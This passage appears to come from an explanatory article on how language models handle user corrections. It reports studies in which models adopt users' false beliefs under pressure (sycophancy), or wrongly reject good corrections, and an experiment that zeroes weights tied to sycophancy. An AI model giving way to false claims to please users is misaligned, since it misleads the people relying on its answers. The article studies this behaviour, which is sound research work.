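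When Gemma could see its earlier answer, the two errors partly cancelled out, and its final confidence was only slightly too high. GPT-4o made both errors too. These are old models choosing between two options, but the result explains part of the puzzle. A model can give a contrary message too much weight and still keep its earlier answer if that answer influences it more.

Switching also fell sharply once Gemma's confidence passed a certain level, so the same model could change its answer readily on one question and rarely on another. Other studies are consistent with this, though they infer confidence from whether the first answer was right. In both *Are You Sure?* and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models gave way more often when their first answer was wrong. In the second study, reasoning before answering reduced switching away from right answers more than from wrong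 ones.

Reasoning did not help every uncertain model. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), Qwen with reasoning turned on adopted a user's false belief in 56.1% of the cases where it had first given an uncertain answer, and Doubao did so in 39.8%. University of Arizona News reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) that seven older models were also easier to mislead on obscure topics, although four of them corrected every error when given a second chance.

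Confidence helps a model judge corrections only as far as it matches the model's accuracy. A model will accept a wrong correction if it is unsure of its right answer, and it will also reject a good correction if it is confident in a wrong one.

### Less sycophancy can mean more stubbornness

Differences between models explain only part of the contradiction. A study of GPT-4o would reach the opposite conclusion from a study of DeepSeek, but Claude Sonnet 5 shows both failures.

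A model that resists users' corrections is not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of users' answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same kind of answer came from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of the answers from these sources were right, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the right ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones, though accepting a wrong answer is more excusable when it comes from a textbook than from a user.

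The models gave some weight to a source's reliability. They followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, the models more often chose the source's answer.

Instructions against sycophancy did not improve this judgement much. They mentioned only the user, but they lowered the models' acceptance of both the user's claims and reliable sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four newest models).

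The link also appears in the models' weights. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models gave way to users less often and performed about as well on other tasks, but they also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead searched for the weights behind accepting reliable sources, about a third of those they found were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share some but not all of their weights. Training might therefore reduce one without the other, which Shapira and colleagues describe as an open goal.
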